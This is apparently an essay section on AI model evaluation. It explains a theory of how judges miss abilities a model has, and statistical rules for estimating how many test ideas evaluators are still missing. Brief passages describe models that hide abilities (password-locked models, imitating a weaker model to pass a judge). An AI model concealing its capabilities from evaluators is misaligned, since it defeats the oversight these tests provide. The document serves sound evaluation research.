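An evaluator can also overlook an ability that is visible in the model's output. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of this, which describes each judge or model by the things it can't tell apart.

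In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. One judge reads only the final answer, so it can sort the solutions into just ten groups, each containing a valid solution and a flawed one. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge as what it sent.

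A model that reads both the answer and the reasoning can pass by replying with any solution that has the right final answer. A model that reads only the answer can pass the same way, so the judge can't tell the two apart. But a model that mistakes every 8 for a 3 has to give the same reply to both digits, so the judge will catch it after sending an 8 and a 3.

The general theorem is that a model can pass every test a judge is able to grade if it draws all the distinctions the judge draws. The model may draw many more and still behave exactly as if it didn't. A pass therefore sets a minimum on what the model can tell apart, but no maximum. Further testing by the same judge doesn't raise that minimum, because the judge still can't tell the same things apart, but replacing the judge or adding a different one can raise it.

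An additional judge helps only if they can tell apart two things that all the existing judges confuse. In the example, a second judge who looks only at the reasoning can sort the solutions into just two groups, far fewer than the first judge can, but together the two judges can tell all 20 solutions apart. If the team instead added ten more judges who read only the final answer, it would still have ten groups. On this view, a team of security specialists may gain more from a mediocre linguist than from another excellent security specialist.

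The theorem needs some strong assumptions:

- An agent either can tell two inputs apart or can't, with nothing in between.
- Its reply depends only on what it perceives in the current question, and it remembers nothing from earlier ones.
- For a pass to guarantee the minimum, the judge has to try every possible input, which is impossible with a language model.
- Every input has at least one acceptable reply, and replies reach the judge unaltered.
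- A model that imitates a weaker one knows how that model behaves and can work out the right replies, however difficult that is.

Mahran slightly relaxes the requirement for fixed replies. If a model can't tell two inputs apart and answers at random, it passes on both at most a quarter of the time. If the judge repeats each input five times, that chance falls to at most 1 in 1,024 (4⁻⁵).

The theorem is also about telling things apart, which a program can do without being useful. For example, a program that copies its input passes the echo test. "Probing harder" here doesn't include fine-tuning, which unlocked most of the password-locked models. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it falls outside the theorem and remains worth doing. Mahran derives several predictions that researchers could test but that are so far only predictions. One is that improving the judge should sometimes expose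 hidden abilities when working harder on prompting the model does not.

The theory assumes that the judge tries everything, so it doesn't cover which tests people think of. It is more relevant when an ability turns up by accident. Suppose a tester asks a model to summarise an anonymous complaint, and the model adds that the writer is probably a nurse from Glasgow. A tester who is checking only the summary's accuracy may see that remark as padding. A privacy specialist would probably try a few more complaints.

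### Estimating what is missing

Evaluators may be able to estimate how far they are from running out of ideas, even without a complete list. The method goes back to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing rule is

chance that the next find is new ≈ number of things seen exactly once ÷ number of all observations

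The reasoning behind the method is to set aside one observation at a time and check whether it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. An observation would have been new only if no other observation matched it, so the share that would have been new is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

Suppose evaluators working separately propose 200 tests, counting repeats, and 30 ideas come up only once. The chance that the next proposal will be one nobody has made yet is then about 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

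A team estimating the chance that its next idea will be new has to count repeats. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear once. To estimate the chance that his next word would be new, you divide 14,376 by the total number of words in those works, including every repeated "the". Dividing by 31,534 leaves out the repeats and wrongly gives 46%. A team that merges duplicates in its list makes the same mistake. Every idea then appears once, so the estimate is 100%.

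Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the rule to estimate the chance that a software user will meet a bug that testing hasn't found. If the observations are independent, the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is safer than being too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. They call the estimate an upper bound, but individual estimates in that simulation fell below the true figure 47% of the time. An evaluator with one sample of 200 proposals should therefore treat the 15% as rough.

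The next new idea could be one of three that remain or one of thousands, so the 15% figure is not the share of harmful uses missing from the list. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes three quantities: the chance that the next find is new, the number of new finds in a longer search, and the total that exists. The naturalist Alexander Corbet wanted to know the second in the 1940s. After two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip.

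The standard answer is now the Good–Toulmin formula. If f₁ is the number of ideas proposed once, f₂ the number proposed twice and so on, and the new search is r times the size of the first, then

expected new ideas = r f₁ − r² f₂ + r³ f₃ − …

Suppose the 200 proposals contain 30 ideas that came up once, 18 twice, 12 three times, 8 four times, 6 five times and 6 six times. A second round of 200 proposals (r = 1) should bring 30 − 18 + 12 − 8 + 6 − 6 = 16 new ideas. For a second round three times as large as the first, the formula gives −3,312, which is impossible. Eriksson and others have better methods for searches somewhat larger than the first, but predicting much further ahead, or estimating the total number of uses from 200 proposals, requires an assumption about how rare the rarest finds are.

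The rule doesn't need a list of possible ideas, so it can put numbers on new uses, which Kauffman and Roli say can't be done. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets it out, the rule needs independent observations from a single source, which can be anything. That assumption is fair for what the same evaluators will propose next week, but hopeless for the next thousand years, the period Kauffman and Roli have in mind for the screwdriver. Their argument limits how far ahead evaluators can estimate, but the rule can still be useful within that limit.

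### When testers think alike

The bigger problem is that the rule estimates what the same kind of people would propose next. If ten security specialists all think of a model as a coding assistant, they will keep proposing the same tests. Perhaps only 6 of their 200 proposals come up just once, which gives an estimate of 3%. That may be quite accurate for an eleventh security specialist, but it is far too low for what attackers might try, because the specialists' agreement does not reduce the number of uses they all overlook.

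Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs. The rule, applied to a fuzzer's results, gives the chance that the fuzzer's next input reveals a new bug, but estimating what users will encounter requires sampling users. The automated search in which about 20% of proposals were still new at the end has the same limitation, because that figure describes only what one language model would propose next.

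Discussion between testers also lowers the estimate. Suppose 30 of the evaluators' 200 proposals are ideas that came up only once. The evaluators then hold a meeting, and 15 of those ideas each get a second vote from a colleague who liked them. Now only 15 of 215 proposals are ideas that came up once, so the estimate drops from 15% to 7%, although nobody has thought of anything new. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting ideas privately before anyone discusses them.

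Using separate teams with different backgrounds can show when members of one team are fixated on the same ideas. Suppose the security specialists estimate that 15% of further proposals would be new, and a second team of fraud investigators and social workers then makes 200 proposals without seeing the first list. If both teams drew on the same stock of ideas, about 30 of the second team's proposals would be missing from the specialists' list. If 90 are missing, or 45%, the specialists were much further from running out of ideas than they had estimated.

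This works only if someone compares the two lists, because pooling them and applying the rule again would hide the difference. Suppose the second team also has 30 ideas that came up once. An idea appears once in the pooled list only if it appeared once in one team's list and never in the other's, so at most 60 of the 400 pooled proposals can be ideas that came up once. The pooled estimate is then at most 15%, even if the two teams share no ideas.

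With more teams, evaluators can count teams instead of proposals. Eriksson recommends something similar for butterflies. Members of a species tend to gather in the same places, so it is more realistic to treat each day's catch as independent than each butterfly. Suppose ten teams from different professions submit lists, and 60 ideas each appear on only one list. That is an average of six unique ideas per team, so an eleventh team should add about six more. This assumes the company chooses the eleventh team in the same way as the others. If all ten teams come from one profession, the estimate will again be too low for people outside it.

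Eriksson also describes a case that no formula can handle, in which all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. Some uses of AI models may be clustered like this. The first forensic linguist to join a project might bring a dozen ideas about identifying authors that no one could have predicted from the earlier proposals.

A large difference between teams can also be misleading, because some of the second team's 90 new proposals might be things no model could do, or things that would hurt nobody. Before comparing the lists, the company could have people from neither team remove the implausible and harmless ideas from both. Those people might discard a real danger because it sounds silly, so it would be worth testing a few of the rejected ideas.
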